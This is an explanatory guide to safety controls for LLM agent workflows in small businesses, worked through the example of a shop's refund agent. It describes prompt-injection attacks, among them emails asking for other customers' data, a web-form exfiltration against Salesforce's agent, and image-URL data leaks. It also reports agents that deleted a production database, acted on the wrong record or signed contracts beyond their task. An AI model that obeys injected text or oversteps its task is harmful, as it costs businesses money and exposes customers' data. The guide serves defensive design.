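# Safety controls for running LLM agent workflows in small organisations

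## What an agent workflow is and why instructions are not controls

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it can draft a reply to a customer, but it cannot send the reply or look up the customer's order. An agent is a program in which an LLM repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result, until it stops or something stops it. An agent workflow is a business process in which an agent does one or more of the steps, whether code or the model sets their order.

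Safety controls for such a workflow limit which mistakes can reach a real system and how much damage they do, and help people reverse them. Large companies have security and operations staff for this. A small organisation, meaning one with fewer than 50 people, usually has neither. For example, an online shop with six employees might use an agent that reads 40 support emails each working day, looks up the orders they mention and proposes refunds, which average €35 and go as high as €400.

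### The agent loop

Suppose a customer writes that a mug from order 4127 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, first assembles the context, which consists of the shop's standing instructions (the prompt), a list of the tools the model may request, and the email. It sends all of this to the model as text. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request for ordinary software to do something, here to read order 4127.

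At this point nothing has happened in the shop's systems. The model has only written a request in an agreed format, which the harness can carry out or refuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a software kit for agents that runs a series of checks at this stage. Any check can decide whether to allow the call or pass it on to the next. If the call is allowed, the harness queries the order database and gets back a name, a delivery date and a price of €35.

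The harness then adds that result to the context and sends the whole text to the model again, because the model retains nothing between calls. On the second pass, the model requests a refund proposal of €35 for damaged goods on order 4127. The harness files the proposal where an employee will see it and adds a confirmation to the context. On the third pass, the model writes a draft reply and requests no tool, which the harness treats as the end of the run. An email without an order number might take ten passes, and nothing in the loop itself guarantees that the run will end.

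Coding agents run on the same loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses the word "harness" for the program that connects user, model and tools in Codex, the company's coding agent. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model reasons at each step, while the harness executes commands, collects outputs, manages permissions and decides when the loop is done. Every pass builds on the text of earlier passes, so errors carry forward. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a survey of agent systems by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists a badly formatted call, a missing result and an unrecovered error as things that can derail a whole run.

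### Fixed steps and open-ended agents

In December 2024 Anthropic published a distinction between workflows and agents that many developers have since adopted. In a workflow, predefined code paths direct the models and tools, while in an agent the model directs its own process and use of tools. Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* points out that many real systems mix the two.

The shop could build a workflow with fixed steps or an open-ended agent. With fixed steps, code takes each email, uses the model to identify the order number and type of complaint, looks up the order, uses the model to draft a reply and puts a proposal in the queue. The model never chooses the next step. With an open-ended agent, the harness offers tools for reading orders, searching customers, proposing refunds and writing replies, and the model chooses which to use next until it is done.

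The open-ended version handles the email with no order number better, because the model can search for the customer by name. But if two customers share that name, the model can refund the wrong one, through a sequence of steps that nobody at the shop planned. A programmer can list every possible sequence in the fixed version before the first run, but for the open-ended version the shop can list only the tools. Its limits therefore have to apply to each tool call, whatever came before.

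### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the harness

The shop wants the agent never to refund more than the customer paid. It can put that rule in the prompt, alongside the email and the order record. The model will usually follow the rule, but its output depends on all of that text, and no step in the loop checks the output against the rule.

Alternatively, the shop can have the harness check each refund against the order total before it goes ahead. A call to refund €350 on a €35 order then fails, whether the model misplaced a decimal point or acted on a customer's claim. This is an enforced control, meaning a limit that code or infrastructure applies whatever the model outputs.

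Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls relying on instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her leading example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. She argues that instructions fail even when nobody is attacking, because models make random errors and follow prompts unreliably, and something as ordinary as a missing file can lead an agent to take unauthorised actions. She would still keep the instructions, since they guide the model towards suitable plans and some policies are too vague to enforce any other way. Code can check a refund ceiling exactly, for example, but not whether a reply is tactful.

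Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, makes the same distinction between permission rules, which the program enforces, and prompt text, which shapes what the model tries to do but does not change what the program allows. An "agent card", a document that records an agent's duties and limits, does not enforce them either, as *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) notes in its survey of agents that run computer networks.

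The most direct measurements of how often prompt rules fail come from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the agent receives a written company policy. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran an agent on the airline tasks with the policy in the prompt, and 66.3% of the calls that changed a booking or other record broke the policy. When code checked each call against rules derived from the same policy, the figure fell to 2.6%, and on the retail tasks it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

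There are reasons to discount those numbers somewhat. The authors work for one company, tested their own system, and used a fairly small open model. A more lenient reading of the rule on customer confirmation lowers the airline figure from 66.3% to 36.8%. The agent also made far fewer changes with the checks in place, 116 compared with 353 without them. Even so, the gap is too large for these caveats to explain fully.

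A smaller study of the same airline tasks shows why a small organisation might not notice an agent's failures. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of a cheap model's failures produced no error: the tool accepted a well-formed request, the booking changed, and the record of the run showed nothing wrong. Adding four short checks in code raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they did not repeat that test and call it only suggestive. OpenAI has released stronger models since. They also did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have done as well, so the study shows that the checks help but not how much a better-worded prompt might.

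Better wording cannot supply facts that the model never sees. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, built office tasks in which the context omitted the fact that determined whether an action was allowed, such as a restriction on who may read a document. Five models broke policy in 95.3% of the risky cases. Adding the general rules to the prompt cut this to 40.7%, ranging from 25% for the best model to 85% for the worst. The cases were designed as traps, and the prompt told the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. The same problem applies to the shop, though. An agent told not to refund a customer whose bank has already returned the money cannot follow that rule if the order record omits the bank's decision. The harness can look up that decision before it accepts a refund.

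Even a much lower failure rate would matter. If the shop's model broke a rule in 1% of runs, 40 emails a day would produce two violations in a five-day week.

### Where enforced controls stop

An enforced control limits only the actions that pass through it. Suppose the shop caps its refund tool at the price paid but also gives the agent a tool that issues discount codes. The agent can still give away €400 in discounts, even though the refund cap works. Giving the agent a general key to the payment provider creates the same problem, because requests made with that key never pass through the refund tool.

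Commercial products have such gaps too. In its guidance on Claude Code, the University of Vermont explains that the built-in sandbox, which the operating system enforces, restricts the commands the agent runs but not the program's own file-reading tool. A file that the agent must never open therefore needs a permission rule as well. Anthropic warns that a rule against a particular command catches the form the model usually writes but "isn't a security boundary" around the program that the command runs.

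Rules can also be wrong. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a sensible rule that refuses a call if the agent has not yet authenticated the customer. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn a similar clause into code, the resulting rule blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past it. In the study by Reddy and colleagues, the check on cancellations blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while the check on baggage blocked 42, only two of them correctly. A team that writes a check has to test it on legitimate requests as well as forbidden ones.

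Somebody also has to choose what happens when the check itself crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call go through, to avoid blocking legitimate work. For refunds, the shop should block the call, because apologising for a delay is better than losing money on a wrong refund.

### How runs go wrong

The largest public collection of agent accidents in this literature comes from Cyera, a security firm that sells a product to address the problem. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 incident reports and counted 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. Cyera promotes its product, Agent Guardian, in *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026). A language model first sorted the reports, and researchers reviewed the result by hand. The published categories add up to 218 cases, not 188, and they include stalled robotaxis,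 which have little to do with office work. Several of the examples rest on one user's bug report. The collection is good evidence that agents do damage without an attacker, most often by deletion (65 cases), but we cannot tell from it how often this happens, because nobody counted the runs that went well.

The kinds of failure are more useful to a small team than the count. An agent can act on the **wrong record**, which Wu and Gong tested for by including three contacts named John Chen. It can act in the **wrong environment**, changing live data when its owner meant a test copy. Halamish and Tokarev describe the deletion of the software company PocketOS's database in April 2026 this way. It can **invent an argument**, filling a required field such as an order number with a plausible value that appears nowhere in the email.

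**Endless repetition** often begins with an obstacle. Reddy and colleagues found that on one airline task, the agent repeatedly met the same refusal without finding a permitted alternative, and it failed all five attempts. The check prevented the forbidden change but could not make the agent stop. Finally, an agent can **read its task too broadly**. An agent asked to settle a complaint about one mug might also cancel the customer's other orders if it has a tool for that.

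An attacker can also use **prompt injection**, which is text in an email, web page or file that the model treats as an instruction although nobody with authority gave it. This can work because the agent loop gives the model the shop's instructions and a stranger's email as parts of the same text. All 40 of the shop's daily emails come from outside, and any of them could contain text telling the agent to approve a €400 refund. Yu and colleagues review methods for training models to prioritise the operator's instructions over such text. These methods reduce the share of attacks that succeed, but some still do.

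In tests on simulated banking tasks, between 35% and 47% of injection attacks succeeded against an agent without defences. With a rule that allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or already paid, no money reached the attacker's account in 288 trials. In eight of those trials, however, the agent sent the payment to another recipient the user had already paid, which the rule allowed. The rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill.

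The table matches each failure to the controls that address it. A typed interface is a tool definition that specifies which actions exist and which values each one accepts. A credential is a key or password that gives software access to a system. Scope is the set of systems and records that a tool or credential can reach and the operations it can perform on them. An execution budget is a hard limit on what a run may consume. An approval gate is a point where the harness holds an action until a person accepts or rejects it.

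| Failure | Example in the shop | Control | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | The refund goes to another customer with the same name | The harness compares the sender's address with the one on the order; approval gate | The wrong one of two orders from the same customer |
| Wrong environment | A trial run changes live orders | Separate credentials for test and live systems, each with a scope of one system | A live credential left in a file that the agent can read |
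| Invented arguments | The model supplies an order number that the email never mentioned | Typed interface, plus a check that the order exists and belongs to the sender | An invented number that matches another of the sender's orders |
| Endless repetition | The agent searches for the same missing order again and again | Execution budget | Waste below the limit |
| Task read too broadly | The agent cancels orders that the complaint did not concern | Narrow scope, with no cancellation tool; approval gate | Misuse of the tools that remain |
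| Prompt injection | An email tells the agent to refund €400 | Narrow scope; typed interface that pays refunds only to the original payment method; approval gate | A false but plausible claim that an employee approves |

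## Choosing the task and listing what the agent could damage

The easiest control is to use an agent only for work that needs one. Before building anything, the shop can go through a week of old support emails, about 200, and note what each one would have taken to handle.

Some need no model. Customers can track a parcel on a tracking page, and can change the delivery address on an account page until the parcel ships. Ordinary code does the same thing every time, and instructions in an email can't make it do something else. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends agents for work that involves judgement, rules too tangled to maintain, or a lot of free text, and advises that otherwise "a deterministic solution may suffice". OpenAI sells the models that agents run on, so its advice to do without one carries some weight. The guide's example of judgement is approving refunds,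 so the shop's complaint emails do qualify as work for an agent.

The emails qualify for a model, but not necessarily for an open-ended agent. Suppose an employee finds that 170 of the 200 can be handled with the same fixed steps, from finding the order number to proposing a refund. The shop can build a workflow for those and leave the other 30, six a day, to a person. An open-ended agent for the remaining emails would be the hardest part of the system to check and would save the least time.

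OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example of what changes when the model chooses the steps. An agent that processes invoices finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone, while conventional software would stop because renewals fall outside its rules.

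### What teams with working agents did

Most teams that have put agents into use chose the more limited design. The most detailed study of this, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main survey results come from the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use.

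Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows with fixed steps. One insurance system always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within the steps but cannot change their order. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints. That agent ran in a sandbox, an environment cut off from live systems, and automated tests checked its output. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five.

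People also do much of the checking. Human review was clearly the most common evaluation method in the paper's survey, chosen by 74% of the 31 people who answered the question, while 52% chose a second model acting as judge. Respondents could choose several methods, so the paper slightly overstates the result when it reports that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation.

Of the interviewed teams, 75% had no formal benchmark (a set of test tasks with known correct results) and relied on user feedback, comparing versions in live use, and monitoring. Four of the five teams that built a benchmark made it from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. The shop could do the same with its old emails and its records of how staff handled them.

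The interviewed teams put output quality ahead of security, and got most of their security by limiting what the agent could do. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses outages, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which engineers carry out. Three teams kept their agents in sandboxes or simulated environments. One team wrote simplified versions of its production tools and let the agent reach only those. Another team gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found this hard to maintain because the agent could get round the settings when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

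Being able to wait for a response also helped. Of the 53 people who answered a question about speed, 66% could accept responses that took minutes or longer, and some interviewed teams ran their agents in hourly or overnight batches. A support email can usually wait until the afternoon, which gives an employee time to read the draft before it goes out.

These findings may not apply to a shop with six employees, since only five of the 20 interviewed teams came from startups and the rest came from late-stage or mature organisations. The researchers found teams through their own professional networks and survey respondents largely through events linked to Berkeley, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They don't present their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study also has no comparison group of failed agents, so it cannot show that short runs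 or fixed steps made these systems work.

The interviewed teams named Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 among the best models they could get. Both are now well behind the leading models, so a team starting today could probably let an agent run for more than 10 steps. Read-only access, however, does not depend on how good the model is, and a small team can set it up without security staff.

### Listing the actions

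For the emails that do need a model, the shop lists every action the agent might take and asks whether the job would fail without it. It also has to decide how large each action should be. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, describe how they approach this at an X-ray laboratory, where a wrong command can damage an instrument. An agent that needs pictures of a sample gets one tool for acquiring an image at a given location, and no separate tools for moving motors and opening shutters. They put the safety limits inside the tool, so that nothing depends on the agent respecting them, and recommend that a person confirm any action that can't be undone. The shop's equivalent is a tool that refunds one order, in place of general access to the payment provider. (Which values such a tool should accept is a question for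 the design of its interface.)

The next step is to estimate how much harm each remaining action could do. OpenAI's guide suggests rating every tool as low, medium or high risk, according to whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. OpenAI's security paper defines the "maximum completed effect" as the worst outcome an agent can bring about before an independent decision has to be made. For an agent that drafts emails for an employee to send, the worst outcome is a bad draft, but if the agent can send the emails itself, the worst outcome is whatever harm a bad email can cause.

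Writing down quantities is better than rating the damage "high", because a shop owner can't tell from that rating whether the business would survive. The inventory below has a row for each action the shop is considering, on the assumption that the agent carries it out without approval. The other assumptions are 40 emails a day, one call per email, and a review of the refunds every Friday by the employee who does the books.

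| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Largest loss from one call | Calls before anyone notices | Can untrusted text influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read order | Nothing to undo, but a leak is permanent | One customer's name, address and purchases | No natural limit, because reading changes nothing that staff would see | Yes: the email supplies the order number |
| Draft reply | Yes, by deleting it | A few minutes of an employee's time | 1, because an employee reads every draft | Yes |
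| Send reply | No | Another customer's details, or a promise worth up to €400 | 80, if the first complaint takes two days | Yes |
| Refund | Rarely, since the customer would have to pay it back | €400 | 200, with a check every Friday | Yes |
| Change address | Only until the parcel ships | A parcel worth up to €400 | 200, if customers wait a week before asking about a missing parcel | Yes |

The owner may underestimate the risk of two actions in this table. Changing an address can lose the shop as much money as a refund can. Customers can change their address themselves on their account page, so the shop can remove this action from the agent. Reading an order changes nothing, but it has no natural limit in the fourth column, and the shop can't take back a customer's details once they have leaked.

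People are most likely to get the fourth column wrong. Each number there should come with a specific event that would reveal the agent's mistake, such as the Friday check or a customer's complaint. If nobody can name one, the entry should be "no limit".

The last column is the same in every row because every run starts with an email from a stranger. The answer can also be yes for an agent that reads only the company's own records, because those records often contain text that strangers wrote. Willison (2026), a software developer who has collected dozens of these cases, describes an attack on Salesforce's agent that researchers demonstrated in 2025. They put instructions into a public web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry, it followed the instructions and sent the email addresses of other sales leads to a server the researchers controlled.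 An attacker could put instructions in the shop's orders in a similar way if customers can type a delivery note.

### Calculating the worst loss

For an action that costs money, the inventory already contains what the owner needs for an estimate:

worst loss = largest value of one call × calls before anyone notices

If the agent can issue 200 refunds a week of up to €400 each, and someone checks them every Friday, the worst loss between checks is €80,000. Limiting each refund to €50 reduces that to €10,000. Checking every working day divides either figure by five.

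| | Check every Friday (200 calls) | Check every day (40 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to €400 | €80,000 | €16,000 |
| Refunds up to €50 | €10,000 | €2,000 |

These figures are ceilings, not forecasts. The business would lose €80,000 only if all 200 emails in a week concerned a €400 order and the agent refunded every one. If it refunded all 200 at the average of €35, the loss would be €7,000. The ceiling is still the right number for deciding whether to run the agent, because a business this small might not survive losing €80,000 but could probably absorb €2,000. Lowering the ceiling to €2,000 takes a few minutes of checking each day, plus an employee's time on refunds above €50. Most refunds are probably smaller than that, since the average is €35.

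The calculation depends on the agent making only one refund per email, but nothing enforces that yet. An agent with a €50 limit could refund a €400 order in eight calls. The harness therefore has to add up the refunds on each order and apply the limit to the total. The figure of 40 emails a day describes an ordinary day, and someone who has found wording that gets the agent to issue refunds could send 300. Only a cap on total refunds per day (one kind of execution budget) keeps refunds under the ceiling however many emails arrive.

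### Untrusted text, private data and a way out

Multiplying amounts works for money but is little help with stolen data. Willison (2025) gives a simpler test for that in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, is exposed to text that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft.

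The theft works by prompt injection. An email to the shop might ask about a mug and then add that, for quality control, the reply should include the names and addresses from the last ten orders. If the agent can read any order and send replies, it can comply. A rule in the prompt against such requests won't reliably stop this, because the attacker can keep rewording the request.

Of the three, the shop can't remove the untrusted text, because the agent's job is to read emails from strangers. It can remove most of the private data by having the harness return only orders that match the sender's email address and send the reply only to that address. If an attacker forges a customer's address, the shop then sends that customer's details to the customer. The shop can also remove the outward channel by having the agent write drafts for an employee to send. Willison considers this channel usually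 the easiest of the three to remove.

Some channels are easy to miss, though. Any tool that can load a web page or an image, or show someone a link to click, can send data out, because the data can be part of the address. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could contain images hosted elsewhere, and when the user opened a message, the request for the image could pass data to an attacker. A shop employee who opens a draft with an embedded image could leak customer data in the same way, so the shop should display drafts as plain text.

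Willison's test has a gap, which he has pointed out himself: it only covers theft of data. An email that talks the agent into a €400 refund doesn't need to get any private data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the test to cover this. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta argues, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
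- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes something or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three should not run by itself, and at a minimum needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected to part of it. Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe", but he argued that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change things can do harm even without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any system that matters, not just private data, so an agent without it can only change things in places like a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". I think Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection, but it also makes the rule stricter than it looks. A payment system matters,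 so the shop's refund agent has all three properties even if it never sees a customer's address, and by Meta's rule it should not pay refunds unsupervised.

That leaves approval by a person, and people are not very good at it. Willison reports a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers were asked to approve the actions of its coding agent as they used it. Partway through each session, one request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic was arguing for a feature that replaces most of these requests with automatic checks, and approving a stream of commands on a test task is different from approving refunds with one's own shop's money. Still, approval works only if the person pays attention to each request, so the shop should save it for the actions where the inventory shows a serious loss.

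Better models might also make the rule unnecessary. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its newest models in the same coding agent, with the automatic checks switched on, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. That is much better than any result available when Willison and Meta wrote their rules. If the attempts had been independent, zero successes in 720 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But they came from only 72 scenarios, so the uncertainty is larger.

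Earlier defences also looked effective until researchers tested them with stronger attacks. Willison summarises a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result before he relies on it. He also doubts that any automatic check could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal part of the task.

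The result is less relevant to the shop than it sounds, because it applies to a particular coding product with its own checks. A support agent that the shop builds on the same model would not have those checks. The shop has no practical way to run 720 attacks of its own, but it would need only an afternoon to restrict which orders the agent can read.

Meta acknowledges that removing one of the three properties does not prevent ordinary mistakes. An agent that misreads a legitimate email can still refund the wrong order, and the limits on amounts and the number of calls keep that loss small.

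## Typed interfaces that restrict what the agent can request

A cap limits the cost of a mistaken refund. The shop can also use a typed interface, which makes many mistakes impossible for the agent to request by limiting what a call may contain.

### From a database command to a refund tool

The quickest way to let an agent issue refunds is to give it a tool that runs any command on the shop's database. The tool's only argument is the text of the command, which the model writes. For the broken mug in order 4127, the command might set the refunded amount to €35 wherever the order number is 4127. If the model leaves out the order number, the command marks every order as refunded. The harness can't easily prevent this, because it would have to work out what an arbitrary command will do before running it. A tool that runs shell commands has the same problem on a larger scale, because it can start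 any program on the computer.

Direct access to the payment provider is a little narrower. The agent can no longer damage the order database, but it can refund any payment the shop has taken, and it may be able to send money to a new account.

A tool that only refunds orders is much narrower. In its simplest form it takes an order number, an amount and a reason, all as free text. It has no argument for the recipient, because the code always returns the money to the card or account the customer paid with. It has none for the currency either, because the code can read that from the order. The shop should leave out every argument that code can look up, since the model can't follow an email's instructions to fill in a field that doesn't exist.

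Free text is still too loose. A German customer writes thirty-five euros as "35,00", which some programs read as 3,500. The shop therefore fixes the permitted values in a schema, a machine-readable description of what a call may contain. In JSON Schema, a widely used format, the tool looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund all or part of one order.",
  "parameters": {
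    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_number": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}$"},
      "amount_cents": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 5000},
      "reason": {"enum": ["damaged", "not_delivered", "wrong_item",
                          "returned", "other"]}
    },
    "required": ["order_number", "amount_cents", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
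  }
}
```

The order number must have four digits. The amount is a whole number of cents, so there is no decimal comma to misread, and it can't exceed the €50 limit from the loss calculation. The reason must come from the list. The last setting makes the harness reject any argument that isn't in the schema. Software often ignores such arguments instead. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent an undeclared argument to five commercial services, and four of them dropped it and returned normal results.

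The same researchers measured the effect of listing the allowed values in the schema. They gave twelve models everyday questions to answer with a people-search service that accepted 18 department names, but its documentation mentioned only one, as an example. All 88 scored attempts used a name the service didn't recognise, and each time it returned an empty result instead of an error. When the researchers added the full list to the schema, none of 89 attempts failed. In 41% of the runs that ended with an empty result, the agent told the user that no such people existed.

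The paper comes from people affiliated with Monid, which sells access to such services through a gateway that checks calls against schemas, so they have an interest in the result. But that interest does not easily explain the gap between 88 failures and none, and they have published the record of every call.

They also recommend exposing few arguments. When they showed the models all 20 arguments that one service offered, two models always filled in a field whose value they couldn't know, while five others never did. The shop could go further and drop the amount from its own tool. The model would name the damaged item, and the code would look up its price.

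General access is still useful when something breaks. Du and colleagues keep low-level access to their laboratory's instruments as a deliberate exception for diagnosis and setup. The shop can give the database command to an employee but not to the agent.

### Four checks before money moves

The harness applies the first check before the model requests anything. It builds the list of tools for each run and leaves out any that the run isn't permitted to use. For example, if an email comes from an address that matches no order, the list doesn't include the refund tool.

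Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, built such a filter for a business application that manages clients, tasks and invoices. For a user with limited rights, the filter offered the model three of the six available actions. When this user asked for a new client record, the model replied that it didn't have that capability. With the filter off, the request reached the application, which refused it with only the message "Forbidden".

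Hiding a tool doesn't replace checking permission, because a model can request a tool that it has invented or seen earlier, and permissions can change during a run. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), the tool list describes what the model may request but grants no authority, and the software checks permission again when it carries out the call. Sohail and Haider's filter leaves out an action if its permission check crashes.

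Next, the harness compares the arguments with the schema. This catches missing fields, text where a number belongs and reasons that aren't on the list. The check is useful because models don't always follow a schema they have seen. In the *SilentProbe* tests, they sent a value from outside the list in 3 of 395 calls.

The third check applies business rules, which a schema can't express because they depend on the order. The code looks up the order and confirms that it belongs to the sender and that the customer's bank hasn't already returned the money. Then it tests the amount:

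amount requested + amount already refunded ≤ the smaller of the price paid and €50

The rule counts earlier refunds because the schema's €50 limit applies to each call separately.

The last check is whether the call clearly refers to one record. Suppose an email says only that a mug arrived broken, and the customer has two recent orders, each containing a mug. The model might supply either order number, and both would pass the earlier checks. The harness can search the email for the supplied number. If it isn't there and the sender has more than one recent order, the harness rejects the call and returns the possible orders, so the model can draft a question to the customer. This also catches most invented order numbers that happen to match another order from the same person.

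Sohail and Haider's application handles ambiguous names similarly. When a user asked it to change John's phone number and three clients had that name, it changed nothing and listed all three. The user then picked one.

### Errors that the model can use

Suppose the customer with the broken mug asks for €45, to cover the mug and her trouble. The model requests 4,500 cents for order 4127. The call fits the schema, but the customer paid only €35, so the business rule rejects it. The harness returns this error to the model:

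```json
{
  "status": "rejected",
  "code": "AMOUNT_TOO_HIGH",
  "field": "amount_cents",
  "received": 4500,
  "maximum": 3500,
  "next_step": "Request no more than 3500, or pass the email to an employee."
}
```

On the next pass through the loop, the model can request 3,500 cents or hand over the email if the customer's claim for compensation needs a decision. If the error message had been only "invalid request", it would not have identified which argument was wrong.

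Sohail and Haider describe one request handled with and without validation. A user asked for a new client called Acme without giving an email address or phone number. With validation on, the error listed both missing fields, the model asked the user for them, and the task took one round. With validation off, the model received only "Failed to create client", guessed the missing values and needed three rounds. Validation also avoided storing made-up contact details.

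Vendors' error messages are often less useful than a gateway's. In the *SilentProbe* tests, all 113 rejections by the gateway named the faulty argument and listed its legal values, while all 14 rejections by the vendors behind it contained only the words "Invalid input". A shop that passes its payment provider's errors to the model unchanged may therefore give it very little information about what went wrong.

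The only controlled test of detailed errors, *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026), found no benefit from them. It compared tools described in prose, tools with schemas, and tools with schemas and detailed errors. Schemas reduced the average number of malformed calls from 5.39 to 3.72, and detailed errors didn't reduce it any further. The result is weak evidence about whether a capable model would use the extra detail, because the model tested had only half a billion parameters and completed none of the tasks under any condition.

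The corrected call must pass every check again. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a design that rechecks corrected calls and stops after a fixed number of repairs. That limit belongs with the execution budget. The shop should also be careful about what it puts in error messages, because the model may copy them into the reply. If an error message lists possible orders, it must include only the sender's own.

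### Paying once when a request repeats

A refund can still go wrong after passing every check. Suppose the payment provider pays out €35, but its response gets lost. The harness gets a timeout, just as it would if the provider had never received the request. If the harness tries again, the customer may receive €70, but if it doesn't, she may receive nothing. The rule on the total amount can't block the second payment, because the harness never recorded the first.

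An idempotency key lets the harness retry a payment request without paying twice, even if it doesn't know whether the first attempt succeeded. The key is a unique label that the harness attaches to the request. The provider stores the label with the result, and if another request arrives with the same label, it returns the stored result instead of paying again.

Each refund needs its own key, which must stay the same across retries. If the harness generates a new key for each attempt, the provider treats the retry as a new refund. If it builds the key from the order number and the amount, a customer who reports a second broken €15 mug from the same order won't get her second refund. The harness can avoid both errors by creating the key when it accepts the model's call and storing it before contacting the provider. The model should never choose the key, because it might write a different one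 on the next pass.

In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) tested this kind of protection with Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Within each pair of runs, only the interface changed, while the task, model, failure and system behind the tool stayed the same. In one set of tasks, the system completed the action and then dropped its response. There, an interface with idempotency and related safeguards reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points across 72 pairs (95% confidence interval 37.5 to 76.4). The benefit was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other two models.

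In another set of tasks, the record or the agent's permission changed between planning and acting. Interfaces that checked again before writing reduced unsafe changes by 50 points (30.6 to 68.1). This can happen at the shop when the customer's bank returns the money while a refund is waiting for an employee's approval. The harness should check the business rules again just before it pays.

Wang also repeated the safety tests on a real database, SQLite. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate actions and three unsafe changes, and the stronger ones produced none. He triggered every failure on purpose, so the results show what happens after a response is lost, but not how often responses are lost. Lost responses are probably rare for the shop, but an idempotency key is still worth having because it adds one field to a request and prevents a double payment.

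Other parts of the study matter less to a small team. Runs recovered from interruptions in every pair when the interface could resume them and in none when it couldn't, which mostly confirms that the feature works. Showing the models only the relevant tools saved about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments models process), but the catalogues held up to 1,000 tools. Giving the agent a way to confirm the outcome reduced false reports of success or failure by 27.8 points overall, with a reduction of 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and none for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported results cautiously.

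When a provider doesn't accept idempotency keys, the harness can check whether the refund exists before trying again, as Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) propose in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. This is less reliable than using a key, since a new refund may take a while to appear in the provider's records. If the check is inconclusive, the harness should leave the refund for an employee. Zhang's system similarly marks such an outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the call.

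A key also can't connect two separate requests for the same refund. If the customer writes twice about her mug, each email starts a run with its own key. The rule on the total blocks the second refund, unless both runs read the order before either has paid. Du and colleagues discuss a similar risk when two commands reach one instrument, and recommend marking the instrument as busy and rejecting further commands. The shop can lock an order in the same way while a refund is in progress.

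### Experiments with the checks on and off

Sohail and Haider ran their whole system on 25 scenarios in seven families: actions the user had no right to take, incomplete requests, ambiguous names, multi-step tasks, requests that crossed into another workspace, ordinary work, and actions not yet published. In one condition, all the safety layers were on. In the other, they switched off the permission filter, validation and confirmation step but left the application's own checks on.

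With the layers on, the system completed 23 of 25 tasks and made no unsafe changes. The two unfinished tasks didn't alter any data. With the layers off, it completed 17 and made two unsafe changes, attaching a note to the wrong client and changing the details of another client it had misidentified. Both changes passed every remaining check because the user had permission, the workspace was right and the data was well formed. The application's own checks did stop all three unauthorised actions.

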